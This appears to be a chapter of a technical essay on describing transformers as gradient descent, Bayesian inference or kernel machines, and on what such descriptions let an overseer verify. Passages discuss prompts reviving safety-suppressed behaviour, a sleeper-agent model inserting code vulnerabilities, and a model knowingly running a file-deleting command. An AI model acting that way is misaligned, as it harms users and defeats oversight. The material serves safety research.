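An attention layer can get the same answer without computing w. Let each example's x be its key, let its y be the value that the layer fetches, and let the new input be the query. The layer has to skip the softmax and use the raw scores, which makes it a linear attention layer. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The weighted sum of the values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6. (With the softmax, the scores would become shares of about 5% and 95%, and the layer would output 3.9.)

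The two results agree for any examples, because both procedures compute (step size/n) × Σ yᵢxᵢx. Gradient descent sums over the examples before multiplying by the new input, while attention multiplies before summing. The same sum is also a kernel prediction, so even this small layer fits more than one known description. Ahn and colleagues prove that a stack of L such layers, with suitable weights, can perform L steps of gradient descent.

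Akyürek and colleagues published a construction of this general kind in 2022, and von Oswald and colleagues published the simpler one used here in 2023. Both constructions show that a transformer could run gradient descent on a small model inside its own activations, but not that training would produce the weights this requires.

The equivalence does let us predict when such a layer would go wrong. Suppose the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), which also follow y = 2x. The slope at w = 0 is now −20, so a step of 0.4 takes w to 8, and the layer predicts 24 for an input of 3. Ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting w directly, would still predict 6. The two methods gave the same answer on the original examples, so nobody could have told from that prompt which method the layer was using.

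### What training finds

Ahn and colleagues proved that a single linear attention layer solving many random problems of this sort has the lowest average error when its weights implement one step of gradient descent, with the step size adapted to the training data. If the inputs vary more in some directions than others, the layer takes different steps in different directions, which is called preconditioning. They report that Zhang and colleagues later proved that training reaches this optimum.

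For n examples whose inputs have d independent coordinates, each with variance 1, the best step size is n/(n + d + 1), which is 0.5 with one coordinate and two examples. The best possible layer would therefore answer 7.5 in the original example, where the right answer is 6. The layer's weights fix the step size in advance, so it can be right on average and still get many prompts wrong.

This is good evidence that a trained toy model runs gradient descent, though the proof covers only one layer, without softmax. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues prove that at certain critical points of the training loss, each layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, and three-layer networks they trained had the predicted structure. They also found that less restricted networks can transform the inputs between steps to make the problem easier. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek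 and colleagues saw behaviour like gradient descent only in small models, and behaviour closer to least squares in larger ones. "Gradient descent" is therefore a loose description of what trained networks do, even on regression problems chosen to suit it.

### Tests on pretrained language models

Shen and colleagues looked for von Oswald and colleagues' construction in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. The construction needs more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA-7B's matrices are much less sparse. This is weak evidence against LLaMA-7B using the construction, because rotating the activation space would make the sparse matrices dense without changing what the model computes.

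Their argument from order is stronger. A gradient step on a batch of examples does not depend on their order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied across orders. The probabilities varied more than when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same items, even with versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time and so depend somewhat on order. Their definition requires equivalent algorithms to give identical outputs, so this result rules out exact equivalence, though the two could still be roughly equivalent.

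Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's answers when the examples were in the prompt with its answers after fine-tuning on the same examples. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the ten most likely next words less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified 42% of news items correctly. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, about what it achieved with a few examples in the prompt. But they could try only a few obvious choices of which weights to fine-tune, so they could not rule out that some other part of LLaMA acts as a small model that learns by gradient descent while reading the prompt.

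*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a claim Dai and colleagues had made earlier that year, that examples in a prompt change a pretrained model's activations much as fine-tuning on those examples would. Deutch and colleagues scored the similarity in direction between the two changes, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They found that Dai and colleagues' version of this score could reach 0.25 for pure noise. On a corrected version, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 0.09 over five datasets, and so did a network with random weights, which cannot learn from its prompt. On a second measure, based on attention scores, the trained model scored 0.22 and the random network 0.15.

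Deutch and colleagues also give a reason to expect low scores. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use information only from earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning the change to each layer also depends on later ones. They designed a form of gradient descent without this dependence on later layers, and the average score over six datasets rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. These tests therefore give little reason to think that a language model fine-tunes itself as it reads.

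### A Bayesian and a lookup table

The Bayesian description is more flexible because it leaves open how the network does the arithmetic. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at first. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After one head the odds are 4 to 1, so the probability of the 80% coin is 0.8, and the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two heads the odds are 16 to 1, and the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.76.

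A much simpler rule gives exactly the same predictions. It keeps one number, d, for heads minus tails, and predicts heads with probability

(0.8 × 4ᵈ + 0.2)/(4ᵈ + 1).

A lookup table with 15 entries could also give the right prediction for every sequence of up to three tosses. Someone who saw only those predictions could not tell the Bayesian, the counter and the table apart.

Calling all three Bayesian is an as-if description, meaning that they predict as if they were weighing the two kinds of coin. A claim about mechanism must be about what happens inside them. The counter would probably also qualify as a Bayesian mechanism, because d can be converted into the probability of each kind of coin and back, and causal abstraction allows such translations. The table would not, because someone could change its entry for "head, head, tail" without affecting its entry for "head, tail, head". It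 also has no prediction for a fifth toss.

The best-known theory is from Xie and colleagues (2022), who call it implicit Bayesian inference. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, and that its text comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and each state produces words with certain probabilities. They also assume that the language model has learned to predict such documents perfectly. Finally, they assume that all the examples in a prompt share one concept and identify it clearly enough to outweigh the prompt's unnatural format. Given enough examples, the model then predicts as a Bayesian would after inferring the concept. Experiments with artificial text supported the theory, but Wu (2026) points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

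### The martingale test

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested large language models for a property that every Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data does not matter. Roughly, the predictor's predictions should not change on average when it adds its own guesses to the data.

In the coin example, the Bayesian predicts heads with probability 0.68 after seeing one head. Suppose it then invents the next toss from its own prediction and treats the result as real. With probability 0.68 it invents a head, and its prediction rises to 0.76. With probability 0.32 it invents a tail, and its prediction drops to 0.5. The average prediction is still 0.68, as the martingale property requires. If the prediction rose to 0.9 after an invented head, the average would be 0.77, and the predictor would have become more confident in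 heads, on average, from evidence it had made up. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

In one example, a medical trial has 100 patients, half of whom have finished treatment. A company asks a language model to fill in results for the other 50 and uses the filled-in results to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model lacks the martingale property, its forecast for a patient can depend on which missing results it fills in first.

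Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on models up to GPT-4. Each time, they let a model continue a series of observations many times over and compared its behaviour with that of a standard Bayesian model:

| Experiment | Data in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 tosses with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads | Most models passed over the next 25 tosses, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, failures were more common |
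| Bell-curve numbers | 100 numbers with an average of −1 | All the models tested failed clearly except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in words | 80 patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models reported, both deviated |

They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as they saw more coin tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses.

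Some failures are to be expected over long runs, since a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore mostly used shorter runs and removed outliers, which makes the remaining failures more convincing. Still, the test assumes that the model treats the data as unordered. A predictor that allowed for a coin slowly wearing down on one side would fail the test even if it followed Bayes' rule perfectly. Passing the test also doesn't show what mechanism the model uses, since the 15-entry table passes for as many tosses as it covers.

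### Near-exact agreement in small networks

Falck and colleagues' failures come from models that learned from everything on the internet. In small networks trained for one task, the agreement with Bayes can be extremely close. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built tasks for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer at every step. They then compared the uncertainty in the network's predictions with the correct uncertainty, in bits. (Four equally likely answers make 2 bits.)

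In one task, each sequence uses a new secret pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for an unseen input. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, too many for it to have memorised. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters differed from the Bayesian answer by 0.003 bits on average. But because no two inputs share an output, finding that answer only requires ruling out the used outputs and spreading the probability evenly over the rest, which a network can do without representing any of the possible pairings.

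Agarwal and colleagues' other main task is harder to solve with a shortcut. Each sequence comes from a new five-state hidden Markov model, which the prompt describes. Predicting correctly requires revising the probability of each state after every symbol. On sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, the network was off by only 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.013 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50, which suggests that the network had learned a procedure it could keep repeating.

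They also trained a version with no attention in its last two layers:

| Network | Error at 20 symbols (bits) | At 30 | At 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| No attention in the last two layers | 0.0016 | 0.56 | 1.79 |

Both networks are close to Bayesian at the length they trained on. At 50 symbols, the second is off by 1.79 bits, while complete uncertainty among five possible symbols is only 2.3 bits. An overseer who tested only sequences of 20 symbols would have had good reason to call both networks Bayesian, but would have been badly wrong about the second on longer inputs.

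Close agreement with Bayesian predictions in the training setting also shows little more than that training succeeded. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and capacity, the standard training objective is lowest when a network of any architecture makes exactly the Bayesian predictions for its training tasks. They limit their claim to the function from inputs to outputs. When they removed single layers in the pairing task, the error rose more than tenfold, which shows that the layers matter but not that they hold probabilities.

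Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) make the same idea precise in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. They split a model's expected squared error into the squared gap between its prediction and the best Bayesian one, and the unavoidable error due to uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the examples leave 4 and 8 as equally likely answers. The best Bayesian prediction is 6, which has an expected squared error of 4. A model that predicts 7 has an expected squared error of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, which is the unavoidable 4 plus the squared gap of 1.

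This split works for any model, even one that predicts badly, so it does not show that in-context learning is Bayesian, despite the paper's title. The substantial result is an upper bound on the gap, and this bound shrinks as the model trains on more and longer prompts. Wakayama and Suzuki prove it for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention and so cannot respond to their order. They also show that the bound loosens in proportion to how far the inputs shift from those in training.

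A follow-up to the pairing task shows how narrow a network's Bayesian skill can be. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) had networks identify which of two kinds of rule produced a sequence. Half the sequences used an arbitrary pairing of 16 symbols, and the other half shifted every number by the same amount, modulo 16. A Bayesian who sees two pairs with the same shift should be 94% sure that a shift produced them, and 99.5% sure after three. With ordinary numbers as symbols, a small transformer was off by 0.12 bits. When the symbols changed meaning in every sequence, it was off by 1.28 bits, even though the start of each sequence listed their order. This change would not affect a true Bayesian's accuracy. Larger networks, with up to 316 million parameters, failed in the same way.

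The same kind of network handled changing symbols well if the rule needed no arithmetic, for example if applying it twice always led back to the start. It also succeeded when the symbols were unfamiliar but kept their meanings throughout training. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the network had trouble combining reading the order of the symbols with doing the arithmetic. If so, "it selects rules like a Bayesian" is true of the network only for some rules and notations, which can't be identified from that description alone.

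### Which prior the network learned

A Bayesian learner's predictions depend on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that transformers trained on the same kind of task can end up with very different priors.

In the simplest setting, a network is given the colours of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It is trained on a limited number of urns. A memorising predictor and a generalising predictor both follow Bayes' rule exactly, but with different priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the training urns, while the generalising predictor's covers the whole distribution the training urns came from.

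With coins in place of urns, suppose the training data contained only coins that land heads 80% or 20% of the time. The memorising predictor is then the Bayesian from the earlier example. A generalising predictor might treat every possible bias as equally likely at the start, in which case its prediction is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Here is how they compare:

| Tosses so far | Memorising prediction of heads | Generalising prediction of heads |
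|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 2 heads | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 12 heads, 8 tails | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The two are almost indistinguishable on short prompts. After 20 tosses, the memorising predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the 80% coin. If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, more tosses will bring that probability closer to 1, even though the answer is wrong.

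Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on urn problems, linear regression and a classification task, and compared their predictions with those of the memorising and generalising predictors. Networks trained on few different tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised at first, then started to memorise as training went on. A theory with three adjustable numbers, which trades off each predictor's fit against its complexity, forecast the networks' predictions almost perfectly without using their weights.

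That last result is encouraging because it means the Bayesian description can predict behaviour in conditions the researchers did not use to fit it. But it also undermines any claim that such a finding will persist through further training. An overseer might test a network halfway through training, correctly find that it predicts like a Bayesian and handles new urns well, and approve more training. The network would still predict like a Bayesian afterwards but might no longer handle new urns well.

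### Small errors on average

The order of examples affects a large language model's predictions, though it would not affect an exact Bayesian's predictions for coin tosses. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this refutes exact equivalence to Bayesian updating but think it matters less than it seems. They measure how much worse the model predicts than the Bayesian, in bits per observation.

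Suppose the Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.68, and a model gives 0.60 for one order of the tosses and 0.76 for another. The model's average over the two orders matches the Bayesian probability exactly, but using either order alone adds about 0.02 bits of expected log loss per toss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected loss from using one order always equals the loss of the averaged prediction plus an extra loss from not averaging.

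In the coin-toss tests, with 256 tosses in the prompt, the average loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version, after a 1% share of random guessing was mixed in to avoid extreme penalties. These averages are impressive, but they can hide differences that matter. In the made-up example, an eight-point swing in a probability adds only 0.02 bits of loss, yet it would change the outcome if somebody acted whenever the probability passed 70%.

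Chlon and colleagues also tested whether a non-Bayesian rule would explain the predictions equally well. One rule sets the probability of heads to the frequency of heads so far. After a single head, it gives tails a probability of zero, and with few examples the models' predictions were clearly closer to the Bayesian predictor's. Another rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before calculating the frequency. The models matched this rule about as well as they matched the Bayesian predictor, which is expected because the add-one rule is the Bayesian formula for the generalising predictor in the table above.

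They went further than most by looking for the mechanism in a pretrained model. Qwen2.5-7B's activations recorded almost exactly how many heads and how many tosses the model had seen. Patching part of the activations from one prompt into another with a different count moved the difference between the scores for "heads" and "tails" 85% to 88% of the way to its value in the first prompt, while patching in random parts had almost no effect. The researchers used a trained search to find the part to copy, so the earlier warning about parasite features applies. Still, this is the best evidence here about a mechanism in a pretrained language model, and it suggests that the model keeps a count. It supports Bayesian updating only in the generous sense in which the rule using d counts as Bayesian.

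### What an overseer can do with the label

One of Wu's arguments applies to any overseer who relies on a model's probabilities, though the paper is mainly about whether Bayesian models can explain, as David Hume tried to, how people come to understand causes. Suppose a hidden switch either leaves a 0 or 1 unchanged or flips it. Two systems see one example, work out the position of the switch, and report the right probability whenever anyone asks. Given a new digit, the first system uses what it has learned, while the second always leaves the digit unchanged. The second system therefore gets every digit wrong when the switch is set to flip, even though its probabilities always match those of the first.

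A complete Bayesian account of decisions would rule out the second system, because it would specify how the probabilities lead to actions. Wu argues that this link between probabilities and actions is an extra assumption, which matching probabilities cannot establish. For example, a language model might correctly estimate that a command will probably delete a user's files and run it anyway. Testing the model's estimates would not reveal this, so an overseer would have to test its actions, or change the internal estimate and see whether the action changes.

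The Bayesian description can be useful for claims about average-case behaviour. An overseer can use it to estimate roughly how fast a model's predictions should improve with more examples and how much uncertainty should remain, which makes departures easier to notice. The evidence for it is strongest when the training tasks are known and the test prompts resemble them, but a deployed language model meets neither condition. Dalal and colleagues tested leading language models on their tasks and found an error about 55 times that of their small specialised network, though they had only partial access to the models' probabilities and treat the figure as a rough indication.

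The Bayesian description also gives a reason to worry that prompts could bring back behaviours that safety training has suppressed. Suppose training has cut a model's prior odds of following some harmful pattern to one in a million. If each example of the pattern in a prompt is four times likelier under the harmful rule than under the safe one, ten examples multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the two rules become equally likely. According to Wakayama and Suzuki, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that Bayesian formulas predict how suppressed behaviours return as a prompt supplies more examples. If training had reduced the odds to zero, no number of examples would bring the pattern back. A model with odds of zero and one with odds of one in a million would behave almost identically on ordinary prompts, so an overseer who knows only that a model is roughly Bayesian cannot tell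 which of the two is about to be deployed.

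## Trained networks rewritten as kernel machines

Bayesian updating fits some networks and not others, so learning that it fits a particular one is informative. Kernel descriptions are much less selective. Mathematicians have proved that versions of them hold for a very wide range of networks trained by gradient descent, whatever those networks have learned. One version is exact, as an overseer would want, but it is far longer than the network it describes.

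### Predicting by similarity

A kernel K(x, x′), the measure of similarity in these descriptions, has to be symmetric and behave like a dot product between two lists of features. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input x with each training example:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b.

Training sets the coefficients a₁ to aₙ and the constant b, which then stay the same for every new input. Suppose such a machine predicts rents from floor area, with a kernel whose value shrinks as the difference between two floor areas grows. Its prediction for a flat of 50 square metres comes mostly from training flats of about that size. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) says kernel machines are interpretable because the closest examples are responsible for the answer.

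### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network's formula contains weights but no training examples. The examples reappear when we ask how training changed the output. For a small change Δw in the weights, a first-order expansion gives

f(x; w + Δw) ≈ f(x; w) + ∇f(x) · Δw,

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. A step of gradient descent is Δw = −η Σ ℓᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where η is the step size and ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. Substituting this into the expansion gives

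change in f(x) ≈ −η Σ ℓᵢK(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

This K gets its name from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). Under K, two inputs are similar if the same weight changes would move both outputs.

A simple example is f(x) = wx, starting at w = 0 and trained on one point, with input 2 and target 6. The gradient with respect to w is ∇f(x) = x, so K(x, x′) = xx′. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to the output is −6 at the start. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 therefore changes the output at x = 5 by 0.1 × 6 × 10 = 6. The same step moves w to 1.2, so calculating the new output directly also gives 1.2 × 5 = 6.

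If the kernel never changes, the training steps add up to a simple formula. With one training point and a starting output of zero, the formula is f(x) = K(x, x₁)y₁/K(x₁, x₁), which gives 10 × 6/4 = 15 at x = 5. Training ends at w = 3, which also gives 3 × 5 = 15.

The kernel stays constant here because the output is a linear function of w. For the model f(x) = w²x, the kernel is 4w²xx′. Training this model on the same point from w = 1 ends at w² = 3, so the kernel triples. Under the first-order expansion around w = 1, w = 2 would fit the point, but the model's actual output at w = 2 is 8.

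### When the kernel stays constant

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In that limit, it depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of its initial weights, regardless of the random values drawn for those weights.

The expansion is more accurate for wide networks because each weight moves less during training. Suppose the output is a sum over N neurons divided by √N. To change the output by a fixed amount, each weight needs to move only about 1/√N as far as it would in a network with one neuron. With 10,000 neurons, that is a hundredth of the distance, so each neuron's response barely changes. Researchers call this lazy training. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists further conditions, including an infinitesimal learning rate and unlimited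 training time.

Whether a wide network trains lazily depends on how its output is scaled. If the sum is divided by N instead of √N, each weight has to move by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the network's features change. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an experiment first run by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its error fell but its weights hardly moved. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons.

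### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, let the kernel change during training. With infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, the first-order expansion is exact at every moment, and adding up the changes gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ ℓᵢ(t)Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the untrained network and Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. Each training example makes its own contribution to the output. To write this as a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel as ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt. The coefficient aᵢ is then the average of −ℓᵢ over training, weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ).

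In the model f(x) = wx, the tangent kernel between 5 and 2 is always 10, and the slope of the loss is −6e⁻⁴ᵗ. The path version therefore looks like this:

| Training time | Path kernel | Coefficient | Output at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.79 | 9.48 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.47 | 14.73 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.15 | 15.00 |

The output settles at 15, as before. But the kernel keeps growing and the coefficient keeps shrinking for as long as training continues, even though the model has almost stopped changing, so neither number is very informative without the other.

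Domingos concluded that deep networks are effectively kernel machines, and that this casts doubt on the common view that they discover new representations of their data. The main objection is that the coefficient aᵢ is an average weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ), so it generally depends on the test input x, as Domingos concedes in a remark after the proof. Coefficients that can vary with x can fit any function. Given a function g and a kernel that is never zero, setting a₁ = g(x)/K(x, x₁) puts g in the form of a kernel machine with a single training example. The training history fixes Domingos's coefficients, so they are not arbitrary in this way, but the form of the equation does not show that a network predicts by similarity to its training examples.

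Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed this dependence for a class of networks. They treat a classifier's outputs as log-probabilities, so the slope of the usual loss is −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others throughout training, and the coefficients cannot vary with x. They also require the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so they start the last layer's weights at zero. They follow the finite steps of actual training and average the test input's gradient along the line between the weights before and after each step.

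For a small network that sorted points into three clusters, the resulting kernel machine matched the network's outputs to within rounding error. But Bell and colleagues note that a different path between the same two sets of weights would give a machine with a different kernel and equivalent outputs.

### Exact and longer than the network

Using the exact version requires the training data and the network's weights at every step of training. For a network with a million weights trained for 10,000 steps, that means replacing a million numbers with ten billion. If understanding requires compression, the exact version makes the network harder to understand.

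Eichin, Du and colleagues extended the exact version to AdamW, a widely used training method, in *ExPLAIND* (2025). They tested it on a transformer that adds modulo 113. The kernel version reproduced all of the network's answers when they averaged gradients over 100 points within each step, but only 75% when they used 10 points.

They also applied it to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, for which they had 37 saved checkpoints rather than a record of every training step. They simulated one training step at each checkpoint and reproduced the change in loss to within about 0.01%. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works for large models, but the experiment did not trace the finished model's outputs back through its real training.

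The contributions can be useful when researchers add them up by layer. In the addition transformer, these totals led Eichin and colleagues to suspect that the middle layers developed a general method first and the outer layers adapted to it later. To test this, they copied the trained attention layer and the layer after it into a fresh network. It generalised within 200 steps, while the original had taken almost 2,000 to reach full accuracy. The kernel scores helped them choose which layers to test, but the evidence for a mechanism came from copying the layers.

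### Features that a fixed kernel lacks

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the fixed-kernel theory in a few lines and then complains: "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." Simon and colleagues give the main reason, which is that lazy networks do not learn features. Fixed-kernel theories therefore often overestimate how much data a real network needs. On some tasks where only a few directions in the input matter, researchers have proved that networks which learn those directions need fewer examples than kernel methods. (*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disagrees about lazy networks, using a definition under which their features do evolve.)

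The kernel may still stabilize partway through training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked it for ten training images in a vision transformer. The kernel changed sharply over the first 50 of 800 passes through the data and looked almost constant after about 200. Ten images is a small sample, and training had already shaped the kernel by then.

Fine-tuning starts from this kind of kernel. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear in the weights. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if the pretrained transformer is wide enough. Fixed-kernel theory might therefore describe a short round of safety training much better than it describes the pretraining before it.

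A trained network's kernel also reflects features the network learned. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) extracted the strongest patterns from the kernels of trained networks that were not lazy. In a network that adds modulo 29, two groups of these patterns matched the Fourier waves the network uses, scoring 27.5 and 26.5 out of 28, compared with about 1.8 for random patterns. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the best patterns identified 13 of 14 grammatical features more accurately than a standard analysis of the activations did. Lin notes that these results are only correlations, since no intervention tested whether the patterns affect behaviour.

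### A kernel machine that learns to add

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) gave kernel machines a way to learn features and trained them on arithmetic modulo 61, using no neural network or gradient descent. One of their kernels was K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)², where the matrix M determines which combinations of inputs count as similar. In each round, they fitted the kernel machine exactly to the training pairs, measured which input directions affected its output most, and updated M to emphasise those directions.

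Accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for the first eight rounds, then rose rapidly to 100%. By then M had developed stripes. The entry connecting a first number a to a second number b depended only on a − b or only on a + b, modulo 61. Matrices like this break down into Fourier waves. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable striped matrices and all the data carries out exactly the Fourier method that earlier researchers had attributed to neural networks. Neural networks they trained on the same tasks developed similar stripes.

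In both the first round and the last, the model was a kernel machine that fitted its training data perfectly, but it failed on almost every new pair in the first and got all of them right in the last. An overseer would want to know whether it had memorised the examples or learned to add. Calling it a kernel machine doesn't distinguish the two, and the information that does is in M.

Feature-learning kernel machines can also help researchers study other models. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) trains them on a language model's activations to find directions for particular concepts, then uses the directions to detect and steer those concepts. Here the kernel machine is a separate tool, much like a probe, and does not replace the language model's computation.

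### Which training examples shaped an output

The path formula is most directly useful for data attribution, which traces a model's output back to its training examples. The formula splits an output into the starting output plus one contribution from each example. But *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as estimating how the output would change if an example were removed or given a different weight, and that change can differ from the example's contribution in the formula.

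Suppose the training data for f(x) = wx contain the point (2, 6) twice. Each copy then contributes 7.5 to the final output of 15 at x = 5. If we delete one copy and train again, the model still ends at w = 3 and the output is still 15, so removing a point that contributed 7.5 has no effect on the output.

Researchers test attribution methods by retraining models on random subsets of the training data and checking whether the attribution scores predict the new models' outputs. In Eichin and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, none of the methods did well. Scores from the exact kernel did about as well as those from TracIn, a simpler method that also compares gradients, and slightly worse than those from another method, TRAK.

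*MAGIC* (2025) instead calculates how an output depends on the weight given to each training example by working backwards through the whole training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this predicts the effect of changing the data almost perfectly, but every output requires its own pass back through training. Applying the tangent kernel to the finished network takes less computation. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) does this to estimate how much more uncertain an output would become without a given group of examples.

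### What the rewriting offers an overseer

Suppose a model like the sleeper agent has written code with a deliberate vulnerability. Attribution might identify the training examples that taught it to do so, and the developer could remove them and retrain. Retraining would also test the attribution, which is an intervention claim about data. But attribution can start only after an investigator has found the vulnerable code.

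The exact kernel machine doesn't help to find the trigger. It reproduces the trigger's effect because it gives the same output as the network for every input, but no term in the sum is labelled as the trigger. Exactness therefore gives little support to claims about worst-case behaviour or claims that something is absent. The formula also has no variable for the prompt's year that an overseer could inspect or edit, whereas the account of the near/far network identified P + Q as the distance. As for persistence, further training adds terms and can change the kernel, although nearly linear fine-tuning might make those changes easier to predict.

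Simon and colleagues, including Jacot, defend this kind of theory on different grounds. They want a mechanics of learning that covers many networks, and they explicitly favour accurate predictions about averages over guarantees about the worst case. For lazy networks, researchers can already predict the average error on new inputs from the architecture and the structure of the data. Analysing how networks behave as they get wider also produced a practical method for choosing learning rates on small models and reusing them on large ones. A circuit found in one network explains much less about networks in general. Simon and colleagues hope the two fields will support each other, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and their theory as its physics.

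This is a reasonable defence of the theory as science, and the theory could help with average-case claims where its assumptions hold. It doesn't help much with rare failures, because two models can have almost the same average error even if only one of them contains a trigger.

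## Simplified descriptions and what they leave out

The exact kernel machine reproduces a network perfectly but is too long to use. Most accounts of networks are instead lossy descriptions, which are simpler than the network but do not reproduce it exactly. Examples include the clock formula for modular addition and any circuit that contains only a few of a model's components. Faithfulness is the degree to which such a description accounts for what the network does, and researchers usually report it as a percentage. If a description scores 90%, an overseer still needs to know what the network can do in the part the description leaves out.

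### When leaving things out is an improvement

Many philosophers of science think that leaving out details can improve an explanation. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens argues that an explanation should contain only difference-makers, the factors that the event depended on. His method for finding them starts with a full causal account of the event, then removes or loosens each detail as long as the rest still entails that the event happened. If a cricket ball breaks a window, the name of the ball's maker is removed, and "weighed 160 grams" is loosened to something like "was heavy enough".

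Strevens also defends idealisations, which are assumptions that scientists know to be false. The earlier derivation of the gas law assumed that every molecule flies from wall to wall without hitting another, which real molecules don't do. Strevens interprets this assumption to mean that collisions make no difference to the law. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" and accepts them when their inaccuracy is negligible for the purpose at hand. Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), arguing that scientists may ignore even large causes outside the pattern they are studying. For example, a biologist modelling how natural selection shapes a trait can leave out the genetics.

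All of these accounts allow a description to omit something only if it doesn't matter to the question. Potochnik's version of this condition is the easiest to satisfy, so it is the riskiest to use in safety work, because a researcher may leave out an uninteresting cause that would worry the overseer.

Where the condition holds, a rougher description can stay accurate for longer than a detailed one. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites evidence that a model's algorithms can persist through training even when the attention heads that carry them out change. Heads are the separate units that make up an attention layer. A description that doesn't name the heads would still be accurate after that change, which helps with persistence claims.

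### Small on average or small everywhere

If a description is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, and relying on it does at most M harm on each of them, the average harm per input is at most p × M. Suppose that in the near/far network with the hidden neuron T, one input in a million has a last number over 100. A description that omits T is then wrong on at most one input in a million, so anyone estimating how often the network answers "far" can ignore T. But however small p is, that description cannot support the claim that the network never answers "near" when the distance exceeds 1.

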